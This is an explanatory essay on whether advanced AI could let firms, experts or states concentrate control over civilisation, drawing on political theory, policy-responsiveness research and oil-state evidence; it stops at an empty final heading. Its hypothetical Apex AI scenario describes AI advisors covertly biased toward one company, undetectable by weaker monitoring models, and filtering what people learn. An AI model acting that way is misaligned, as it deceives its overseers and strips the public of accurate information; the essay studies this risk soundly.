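# Concentration of control over civilisation in experts, technology firms and states as a risk from advanced AI

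## The claim and its background

Some researchers argue that advanced AI could concentrate control on a larger scale than any past empire did. Control is concentrated when a small group, such as officials, company executives or a body of experts, can settle the decisions that shape most people's lives, and the rest cannot effectively contest or reverse them. Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled humans at most tasks that institutions now need people for.

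Rulers and owners need other people to grow food, staff offices and fight, which gives those people some leverage over them. The worry is that people would lose much of this leverage if machines did the same work.

Power is already uneven. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems. But nobody is close to controlling everything. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output, and even that overstates its share, since revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers.

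Set out as an argument, the claim has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can replace most of the human work that institutions depend on.
2. The most capable AI stays in few hands.
3. Those who hold it can turn it into control over collective decisions.
4. They then have little reason to heed the public.
5. The arrangement lasts, and it does great harm.

The argument holds only if all five of its premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole argument about a 3% chance. At 80% each, the figure rises to about 33%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the early premises, if true, raise the probability of the later ones. 80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration far from guaranteed but likely enough to be very concerning.

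On the first premise, large undertakings have depended on many people, each of whom could in principle have refused to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. No one knows when AI might make such workers unnecessary. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating all labour only by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between the answers is a good reason not to rely on either. The premise requires AI to automate only most of the work that gives people leverage, not all labour.

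### Why the best AI might stay in few hands

Companies train and run AI systems on compute, meaning chips and data centres, and few can afford enough of it to build frontier models. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok-4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Open-weight models work against this concentration because their developers publish the trained parameters, which others can then run and alter. If open-weight models kept up with the best private ones, premise 2 would be much weaker, although whoever owned the most compute could still run the most copies.

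The argument that a lead in AI would widen relies on an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases its case for one on growth rates. The compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and improvements after the main training run added another threefold a year, according to an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Combined, these gains improve the best models as if training compute were growing more than thirtyfold a year, while global research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI contributes about as much to research as humans do, total research effort should start to grow far faster than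 it ever has.

The inputs are less certain than their product suggests. The 90% interval for annual compute growth in 2022–2024 ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Research also needs experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains where experiments are expensive or slow.

They also give a toy model of how accelerating growth affects a head start. An economy has size e^(t^n) at time t, and a leader follows the same curve a fixed time c ahead. The leader's economy is then e^((t+c)^n − t^n) times the follower's. With n = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, this ratio is constant, at about 2.7 for c = 1. With n = 2 and the same head start, it is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2, and it keeps growing even though the follower stays just one unit of time behind. The model leaves out copying, theft and trade, which are how laggards usually catch up.

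Test scores give some idea of the pace of AI progress. In early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that by 2025 the best models outscored people who held or were studying for doctorates in those subjects. But answering set questions is a narrower skill than carrying out a research project, and an intelligence explosion would need AI that can do the research.

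### From capability to control

80,000 Hours describes three ways a group with the best AI could turn that advantage into control. It might seize power, meaning take control of a state or another major institution unlawfully or illegitimately. It might grow so rich that it can bypass existing institutions. Or it might interfere with other people's ability to find out what is happening and organise against it. The experts Hadshar consulted disagreed about which of these matters most. The three could also reinforce each other, since money buys political influence and a confused public is easier to steal from.

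In premise 4, indifference to the public will means having no sufficient reason, whether electoral, economic, legal or coercive, to change course when most people object. It need not involve hostility. Besides their mandate, democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. That reason would be much weaker if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. But elections would remain, and officials who could lose office would still have a reason to listen. 80,000 Hours answers that events might move faster than the electoral cycle and that lobbying and misinformation might distort the vote. Both could happen, but neither follows from automation alone, so premise 4 needs more support than premise 1 gives it.

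The last premise combines a claim about duration with a claim about harm. The first is that concentrated control can become entrenched, meaning hard to contest or undo. Strikes are ineffective when nobody needs the strikers' labour, and a government run by AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death. The harms range from atrocities to a future, perhaps a comfortable one, that a small group chose for everyone else.

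### AI that does as its controllers wish

None of the five premises requires an AI system to malfunction or resist human control. This distinguishes the claim from much of the writing on extreme risks from AI, which concerns loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems act against human direction and no human group can correct them. The usual remedy for loss of control is alignment, which means that an AI system reliably pursues the aims its controllers intend, but alignment in this sense does not settle who those controllers are.

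MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a danger separate from misalignment. They object to the common view that everything depends on alignment, with humanity losing power for good if it fails and AI solving the remaining problems if it succeeds. Alignment may make premise 3 easier to satisfy, because dictators now depend on supporters who can desert them, and a completely loyal automated army would end that dependence. Conversely, 80,000 Hours points out that people who distrust their AI systems might hesitate to stage a coup with them, in case the systems turned on them too.

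This risk fits a little awkwardly into the usual classifications. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They place the concentration of power in the last group, among harms that emerge from collective dynamics without any single system behaving badly. That placement suits a slow drift of wealth and influence much better than a coup, which has culprits and looks like misuse. Grey and Segerie grant that their categories overlap, and most of this subject falls within that overlap.

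### Where the idea comes from

One early term in this debate is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term is deliberately neutral and covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone found it in their interest to enforce. A singleton could stop arms races and, if set up early enough, keep one state or elite from exploiting a decisive technological lead. The concept has therefore been used both by people who want more central authority and by people who fear it. Bostrom also warned that a singleton would remove every outside corrective, since no rival state could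 overtake a failing regime and its people would have nowhere to emigrate and no better example abroad. He thought a lead in AI was one plausible way for a singleton to form, and that once formed it might be permanent.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the risk of lasting totalitarian rule in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a preview on the economics site Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian regimes were inherently short-lived or had ended early by luck, and concluded that it was mostly luck. The Nazis fell to foreign armies, while the Soviet and Chinese systems softened because the successors to Stalin and Mao were unwilling to keep doing what was needed to maintain them. A world state with no freer neighbours, or a technology that solved the problem of succession, could make totalitarian rule last longer. Caplan's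 chapter puts the chance of a world totalitarian government that arises within a thousand years and lasts a thousand more at 5%, which he admits is a guess. The figure falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not shrink and rises to 25% if only one is left.

Caplan worried about brain scans, genetic screening and longer lives for dictators. He discusses AI in a footnote responding to Bostrom, who had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible, given modern communications, that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. This flatly denies premise 2, and it has held up only in part. Ideas do leak quickly, and a model's parameters can too, but rivals can't obtain data centres through leaks.

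The argument took its present form in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, described a slow decline of human influence as the economy, the state and culture come to run on AI, without any single seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, described a sudden seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the many human helpers a coup normally requires. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours draws on both lines of work but covers only outcomes in which some humans end up holding the power. As of September 2025, she knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

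### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours illustrates the argument with a story about invented companies, which it calls very stylised. In 2029 a US firm, Apex AI, builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists, and an intelligence explosion follows. Competitors, some of them Chinese, begin their own within months (premise 2, though only weakly). The US government, afraid of China's industrial base, puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisors (premise 2 more strongly, and the start of premise 3). By 2032 AI has replaced enough workers that unemployment is rising and AI companies generate most federal tax revenue (premise 1, which sets up premise 4). The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers,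 while most citizens have only limited consumer versions (premise 2). The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would control 60% of the compute behind US AI systems. The council's economic models forecast that blocking it would lead to collapse and a Chinese lead, people's personal AI advisors defend the merger, and the proposal fails. All the council's systems run on Apex architecture and favour Apex too subtly for weaker models to detect (premise 3). By 2035 the US economy has tripled and other nations have stagnated. AI systems controlled by the two firms' executives draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what everyone else learns (premises 3 and 4). The executives could seize the council and dictate terms abroad but don't need to (the part of premise 5 about duration).

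The council's AI systems illustrate the separate claim about obedience well, because they do exactly what Apex wants while being misaligned from the council's point of view. The story illustrates premise 4 less well, because people have been talked out of objecting, which leaves the executives no public objections to ignore. It also shows little of the harm in premise 5, for which Hadshar argues separately. The plot has a gap where premise 2 matters most. China starts an intelligence explosion within months of Apex, but six years later its economy has stagnated along with everyone else's, for no stated reason.

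## What concentrated control means

In the Apex AI story, the president stays in office and the Oversight Council keeps meeting. Whether the executives nonetheless control the country depends on what counts as power.

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts this definition to mean an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. A group therefore has power if nobody dares to oppose it or if it has persuaded everyone to agree with it.

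Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three conditions:

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or ideological.
2. That power is enough to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The disempowerment becomes entrenched, in a self-reinforcing order that nobody else can meaningfully contest or reverse.

An actor can sometimes gain power through AI without exclusive access to the best systems. Stead and Hobbs's definition includes a government that combines AI with its existing security apparatus, and a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all the economic benefit. It therefore covers some outcomes left out by premise 2, which is about the best AI staying in few hands.

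The condition about disempowerment is ambiguous. As worded, it requires only that the group has the power to disempower a majority, but Stead and Hobbs explain it as requiring the group to use that power. Concentrated control is the broader idea because it does not require the group to have harmed anyone yet.

### Where power comes from

Michael Mann, another sociologist, distinguished four sources of power in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from running the state. People can convert one into another, but only up to a point. A rich donor can fund a candidate, but billionaires don't command armies, and a senior police official can't easily become a billionaire.

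This separation protects everyone else. Advanced AI could weaken it, because similar systems might write propaganda, manage factories, fly drones and staff ministries. Stead and Hobbs divide disempowerment along much the same lines as Mann. Their examples include coups and the corporate capture of governing bodies, the loss of income from work, automated surveillance and enforcement, and control over what people know and believe.

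Mann's list leaves open how to recognise power when there is no open dispute. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that looking only at who wins open disputes misses much of the power a group can have. A group can also keep an issue off the agenda, so that no dispute takes place, or shape what people want, so that they never develop a grievance.

The idea of shaped wants is useful but easy to abuse. If contented people count as controlled, it is hard to see what evidence could show that they were free. A more modest test is whether the group controls the information people would need to reach a different view and has filtered it in its own favour, as the executives in the Apex story did.

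### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit has made the best-known case for counting power even when its holder never uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, in the tradition he helped revive, domination means having discretionary power to interfere with other people's choices, even if one chooses not to. A standard example, which Pettit repeated in an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, is the slave with a kindly master. The slave may go for years without an unwelcome order, but he does as he likes only because the master lets him, and he has no recourse if the master's mood changes or a crueller heir takes over. On this view, to be free, people need protection that would hold even if the powerful wished them ill.

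Taxes and speed limits interfere with people, but Pettit objects only to arbitrary interference. According to *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), he thinks this sets his view apart from liberalism.

This could make domination far too common. Keith Dowding pointed out that for any person, some coalition of others could stop them from doing something. If that were enough for domination, everyone would dominate everyone. Pettit and Christian List reply that a collection of people dominates only if it is organised to act as one agent. Frank Lovett also includes people who have nearly solved the problem of coordinating, such as wealthy diners who can expect the staff and one another to help eject a homeless man from a restaurant. On this view, ten AI executives who could in theory band together do not yet have concentrated control, but they might if they already sat on the same council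 and shared an interest.

Coordination matters just as much for the public. Thomas Simpson observed that citizens can check a government without organising in advance, because a provocation brings them into the streets together. So if surveillance or confusion stops people from acting together, they can lose the ability to contest decisions even while they keep all their formal rights.

Concentrated control requires a group that could have decided otherwise. Pettit and Lovett similarly deny that markets or social norms can dominate people when nobody is in charge, though some other philosophers think they can. If a society changes in ways no one chose, as in gradual disempowerment, that is a different problem, at least until someone becomes able to direct the changes.

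### Inequality, monopoly, autocracy and delegation

Concentrated control is different from inequality, which concerns who has more. A society can have very unequal incomes while its poorer majority still outvotes the rich, and a ruling committee could pay everyone the same wage while letting no one else decide anything. Large fortunes do, however, make concentrated control easier to acquire.

A monopoly controls a market. Its customers cannot buy elsewhere, but a legislature can cap its prices or break it up. The monopoly has concentrated control only if it can stop the legislature from doing so, and if what it controls matters to most people's lives.

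Autocracy comes closest to concentrated control over civilisation, but an autocrat's control usually stops at the border, and most autocrats depend on generals and officials who could remove them. People without free and fair elections live under many separate regimes. One group, or a few acting together, would control a whole civilisation only if they had similar power over most people, and they need not be a government.

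Lawful delegation to experts can look like concentrated control to the people it affects, since patients don't vote on surgery and parliaments leave drug approval to specialists. It differs in that whoever delegated the task can take it back. They can gradually lose that ability without any change in the law, for instance if a legislature no longer employs anyone who understands the work.

### Five test cases

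**An independent central bank** in most countries holds delegated power, not concentrated control. A small committee sets interest rates, which affect almost everyone's mortgage, savings or job, and voters cannot overrule it. But the legislature wrote the bank's mandate and can rewrite it, and the committee members' terms run out. The case is less clear when the mandate is harder to change. Amending the European Central Bank's core mandate, for example, takes a treaty change that every EU member state must ratify. Even that bank falls outside the definition, mostly because its remit is narrow and it can't pass laws or command police.

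Suppose one company's AI systems run tax collection and the hospitals, and the state could not last a month without them. Stead and Hobbs warn that an actor controlling indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms and resist governance. The state has courts, police and the power to nationalise, but how much these help depends on how long a replacement would take and whether anyone outside the company could operate the seized systems. The company also needs the state's contracts and legal protection, so a shutdown would hurt both. If the company can only overcharge, it is a monopoly, but if ministers drop bills because they know how much harm a shutdown would do, it has concentrated control. On Pettit's account, it has this control before it makes any threat.

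When most people support an autocrat, they are getting what they want, so whether he has concentrated control depends on what would happen if they changed their minds. Some autocrats would fall within weeks of losing their popularity, and their hold is weaker than it looks. An autocrat whose police would keep him in office anyway has concentrated control over his country, even at 80% approval. The approval rating is also poor evidence of what people want if he owns the television stations.

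Control is concentrated when a benevolent ruler governs a rich population that cannot vote, because he decides everything and nobody can overrule him. The case is less clear under Stead and Hobbs's stricter reading, which requires the group to use its power to disempower people. But they treat political disempowerment separately from economic disempowerment, and people with no vote lack political power however rich they are. Someone who cares only about welfare may ask what there is to complain about. One answer is that the ruler may change or die. A more contested answer is that adults should not have to live by somebody else's permission. The definition should leave open how bad this outcome would be, which premise 5 addresses.

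**An elected government could choose freely, but only among policies that one company's AI puts in front of it.** Lukes's point about agendas applies directly, because the supplier decides what ministers never consider. Civil servants already have some of this influence, but they disagree with one another, leak and resign, and ministers can also ask universities, unions or their own party. If those alternatives stay competent, the supplier is only an influential adviser. If they all rely on the same supplier, or can't match its work, the supplier has concentrated control over the country even though its elections are fair. This control would be very hard to detect from voting records, since the government never loses a vote it wanted to win.

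### Measuring indifference to the public will

The autocrat and the benevolent ruler both show why premise 4 concerns more than whether people get what they want. Indifference to the public will depends on what reasons rulers have to change course, and nobody can observe reasons directly. Political scientists measure responsiveness instead, meaning how much more likely a policy becomes as support for it rises:

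Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

The slope β measures responsiveness. The constant α shows whether there is more or less policy than the public wants, and e stands for everything else. If β is close to zero, public opinion makes little difference to policy. But a positive β does not rule out indifference, because rulers may want the same things as the public. The kindly master would also score well on responsiveness. Telling whether rulers respond to the public or just agree with it requires cases where those with influence and everyone else disagree.

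Martin Gilens assembled the most comprehensive US data on whether policy follows public support, covering 1,779 potential policies from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support for each policy at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and recorded whether it became law within four years. Across the full set, policies with more support passed more often, and this held for all three income groups. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns, 2026) reports that the slope of this relationship was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

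But these groups mostly want the same things. The correlation between middle-income and affluent preferences is 0.94. Gilens therefore looked separately at the 723 policies on which the poor and the affluent differed by more than 10 percentage points. The slope fell to 0.02 for the poor and was 0.46 for the affluent.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reanalysed all 1,779 policies, using a single model to estimate the influence of the median citizen, the affluent and 43 interest groups, each with the others held constant. The estimates were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03 for the median citizen, the latter indistinguishable from zero. A policy change passed about 18% of the time when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

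### What the critics found

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win* that affluent and middle-income people agreed on policy more than 90% of the time. Majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on just 185 policies. The middle-income group got its way on 87 of these, or 47%, and the affluent on the other 53%. Branham says in Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* that the two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

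In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens answers critics of this kind by distinguishing influence over policy from agreement with it. He says ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but perhaps only because richer people want them too. If so, they are like the slave with the kindly master, and counting how often they get their way would not reveal their lack of influence.

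Enns had argued earlier, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, that even when the middle class and the affluent want different things, policy ends up about where it would if policymakers followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied that there was too little coincidental representation for middle-income Americans to be satisfied with the results. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns disputed how much there was but agreed that relying on it can be worrying.

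Other critics doubted that the model could measure influence at all. Bashir (2015) argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that it tended to underestimate the influence of average citizens, and Gilens and Page published a response to his simulation.

The latest test, by Enns in May 2026, is more damaging to the original finding. He traces the near-zero slope for the poor to Simpson's paradox, in which combining two sets of data removes or reverses a trend that appears in each. At any given level of support, policies that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass. On a graph of support among the poor, those policies sit towards the left, because the poor like them less, and pass more often, while the policies that the poor like more sit towards the right and pass less often. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor pass more often, but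 a single line through both sets is flat. On a graph of affluent support the positions are swapped, so the single line is too steep.

Enns checked this with 1,000 simulated datasets in which both groups had the same influence, a slope of 0.164 each. Gilens's method typically returned −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to its results on the real data. When Enns reanalysed the real data with an added term to account for which group liked the policy more, the slopes became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

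Enns warns against reading that result as equality. He also simulated a country in which policy followed only the affluent, and removed the distortion by trimming the two sets until their levels of support matched. The analysis still gave a slope of 0.31 for the poor, even though they had no influence in the simulation. The groups' preferences are too similar for anyone to tell from these data whom policy follows. The data therefore support neither the finding that ordinary Americans have no influence nor the claim that they have as much as the affluent.

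Enns gets a clearer result for the public as a whole. In a model that also includes interest groups, the coefficient is 3.11 for public opinion and 2.37 for business groups, and the difference is not statistically significant. He admits this may not be the true model. Still, it would be surprising if the public had no influence in a country where people on low and middle incomes form a majority and could vote out politicians who ignored them.

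The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much the political conclusion changes. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), he put it to Enns that policies still pass more often when the affluent want them more than others do, which is close to what most people took from Gilens. Enns doubts that this gives the affluent an advantage. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The cut was more likely to pass because the affluent disliked it less, but most of them still opposed it. Enns suggests that billionaires, organised interests or politicians themselves may explain the pattern.

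### An unequal starting point

Gelman and Enns agree that the data leave out the truly rich. In 2022, a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Enns thinks the superrich probably have undue influence. The main support for this view is indirect. Membership of their political networks can require annual donations larger than an "affluent" family's whole income.

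Influence over American policy is therefore very probably unequal already, and nobody has measured by how much. But if public opinion matters about as much as business lobbying, as Enns's estimates suggest, ordinary people still have a good deal of influence to lose if advanced AI concentrates control.

The missing evidence concerns the people who matter most to the argument about AI, because the owners of leading AI companies are far richer than anyone these surveys describe. Gilens's data also cover only proposals that pollsters asked about, so they would not show a company keeping an idea from becoming a proposal. A fall in β for the general public would be a warning sign, but control over the agenda could grow a lot before β changed.

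## Influence when human work is not needed

Ordinary people get some of their influence over policy from elections and much of the rest from leverage. The more their influence depends on their work being needed, the more premise 1 (AI can replace that work) supports premise 4 (those who control the AI would have little reason to listen to the public).

Being needed gives people influence in several ways. Strikes reduce an employer's output, so an employer who can't quickly find replacements may prefer to raise pay. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep people healthy and employed. A state that fights with mass armies needs large numbers of people to serve and obey orders, and it may have to offer them something in return.

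People have leverage only if they can withhold what others need from them, and acting together helps a great deal. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers but gave them almost nothing, because they could force them to work.

### A ruler's calculation

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that workers demand free secondary schools, which would cost their ruler 10. If he refuses, there is a 0.5 chance of a general strike, which would cost him 40 in lost output. He concedes if

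chance of a strike × output lost > cost of conceding

The expected loss is 0.5 × 40 = 20, which is more than 10, so he concedes. If automation cuts the output lost to 4, the expected loss is only 2, and he refuses. Better organisation no longer helps the workers, because he would lose only 4 even if a strike were certain.

Partial automation can also have this effect. If the chance of a strike stays at 0.5, the ruler stops conceding once the possible loss falls below 20, half of what it was. The effect also depends on which jobs are left. If the last human workers run the power grid, they could still stop everything, and they would have more leverage than before while everyone else would have less.

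The ruler may have other reasons to concede. If refusing also carries a 0.3 chance of losing an election, and he values office at 50, his expected loss from refusing rises from 2 to 17, so he concedes. He also concedes if AI lowers the cost of schooling to 1. Automation reduces how much a ruler can lose from a strike, but premise 4 also requires his other reasons to concede to be weak.

### Why a promise was not enough

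A frightened ruler can make a concession and withdraw it once the danger has passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this a commitment problem and credits Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who won that year's economics prize, with showing how it helps bad institutions persist.

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) uses the same idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them. In the model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. In some periods the poor could overthrow the elite, though this would destroy part of the country's wealth. In other periods a revolt would gain them nothing. Once everyone knows which kind of period it is, the elite either extend the vote permanently or keep power and decide how much to redistribute. The poor then decide whether to revolt. If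 they have the vote, they set the tax themselves.

The elite's promise to redistribute is good only while revolt is possible, because in quiet periods they go back to taxing nothing. For a poor person, the vote is therefore worth more than the elite's best promise by

β(1 − q)d / (1 − β)

Here d is what the person gains from full redistribution in one period. The chance that revolt is possible in any given period is q, so 1 − q is the chance that the elite stop paying. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to the next period compared with this one, and β/(1 − β) is the total weight they give to all future periods.

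If q is close to 1, the elite have to keep paying, so a promise to do so is worth almost as much to the poor as the vote. If q is low, the poor don't believe the promise, and the elite can prevent a revolution only by giving them the vote. A strong workers' movement can therefore delay democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state while Britain got wider voting rights.

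The British record fits their account fairly well. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park came a year before the Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. The Conservatives passed the 1867 Act and lost the election the next year, which counts against the rival explanation that politicians extended the vote to win elections. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden became democracies, which counts against another explanation, that these ideas changed the elite's values.

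Revolutions abroad seem to have had a similar effect. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy, because heavily armed populations are not much more likely to live in democracies. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt, since crowds and mutinies can bring down a government whose citizens own few guns.

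In Acemoglu and Robinson's model in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, people's leverage comes from the threat of revolution rather than from strikes. They argue that this threat is greatest when people have little to lose by revolting, for example in a recession, so losing their jobs might make people more willing to revolt. Automating work would therefore not remove this kind of leverage unless AI also made revolts easier to defeat, for instance by replacing soldiers who might refuse orders.

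Second, the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. If revolt became impossible, an autocracy in the model would never democratise, but an existing democracy would continue. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by saying that people are hard to exclude once they have votes and parties, though they accept that coups happen. Anyone who uses the model to predict the end of existing democracies has to replace this assumption with another.

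### Automation and the incentives of the powerful

In *Is democracy a fad?*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2021) makes this case from history as well as incentives. He points out that nearly all states were dictatorships until about two centuries ago, and that other trends as long as the move to democracy have reversed. European witch-hunting, for example, spread quickly in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

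This history is better evidence about states than about people. The political scientist David Stasavage says in a 2021 Democracy Paradox interview, *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*, that early forms of democracy, such as that of the Huron people of North America, arose independently in many societies. Government by consent may therefore come more naturally to people than the record of large states suggests. Two centuries is also too short a period for a confident forecast in either direction.

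Garfinkel's argument about incentives does not depend on how long the trend has lasted. He follows Acemoglu and Robinson in thinking that industrialisation made elites less afraid of democracy and more afraid of resisting it. Factories are harder to divide up than land, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Industrial owners also benefit from public schooling because they need educated workers. City crowds, conscript armies and long supply chains made unrest more dangerous.

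Automation could reverse both changes. Elites would gain nothing from educating people whose work they did not need, and they could use machines to suppress protests. They would also have more to lose from democracy, because a large class living on welfare might vote for radical redistribution. Redistributing income from machines would also disrupt production less than redistributing income from work. In Garfinkel's account, conditions happen to suit democracy in the present period, between industrialisation and widespread automation. He would bet against democracy lasting, but he thinks the economic theories are hard to confirm and leave out culture.

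Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument to companies. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect whether those organisations keep their power. The intelligence curse is the loss of the incentive to invest in people once general AI produces the value instead. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than countries with more varied economies.

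Under the intelligence curse, companies would stop hiring, and governments would get their revenue from AI companies and firms that use AI. Schools would no longer pay for themselves by producing taxable workers. People would also lose their importance as consumers, since companies could trade with one another and with the rich. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one caused by oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its offices and army.

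The website The Intelligence Curse does not present the outcome as inevitable. Most of its proposals aim to keep people economically useful, for example by building AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. It expresses less hope for laws and institutions on their own, which it describes as unstable while the underlying incentives work against them.

### States that live on oil

Oil states provide a partial test, because their governments can pay for themselves without taxing people much. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. So were exports of other minerals, but not those of other commodities. This roughly fits the argument about leverage, since farming employs many more people than mining and its income usually goes to private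 growers.

Ross tested three explanations. Governments with oil money might keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less in return. They might spend more on internal security. Or oil might make a country richer without the social and cultural changes that usually come with growth and encourage democracy. He found at least limited support for all three. Only the first depends directly on the state no longer needing people's money. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury's objection to it, that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

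Oil and autocracy might also go together for some other reason. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had not properly accounted for lasting differences between countries, such as their history before oil. An autocracy might rely on oil because it never developed other industries, in which case oil would not have caused the autocracy. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence of a resource curse, according to the summary in a response to their work, Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2012).

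This is a serious challenge to Ross's original finding. But an average over two centuries could hide a more recent effect, because for much of that time foreign companies kept a large part of the oil money that governments now collect. Comparing each country with its own past also reveals little about countries that were autocracies for the whole period.

Other work suggests that the effect depends on where and when a country finds oil. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports a finding by the political scientist Thad Dunning that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

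Autocrats also differ in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and had each had the same ruler since the 1970s. Deaths in early childhood in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and most people there remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis therefore had some leverage even though the state did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can withdraw such welfare, and that AI surveillance would help them stop revolts before they began.

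Norway is the standard counterexample. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, yet it is a stable democracy with a public investment fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. When it found oil, it was already a democracy with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine accept the example but doubt that many countries could copy it.

Norway has also continued to depend on its people. Most state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians do most of the country's work. In Ross's figures, mostly from 1995, fuel exports equalled about 13% of Norway's GDP, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can handle a great deal of unearned income, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if most citizens had no economic leverage.

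The oil evidence makes it plausible that unearned revenue helps some autocrats stay in power, but gives little reason to think that such revenue alone would bring down an established democracy.

### Soldiers and the vote

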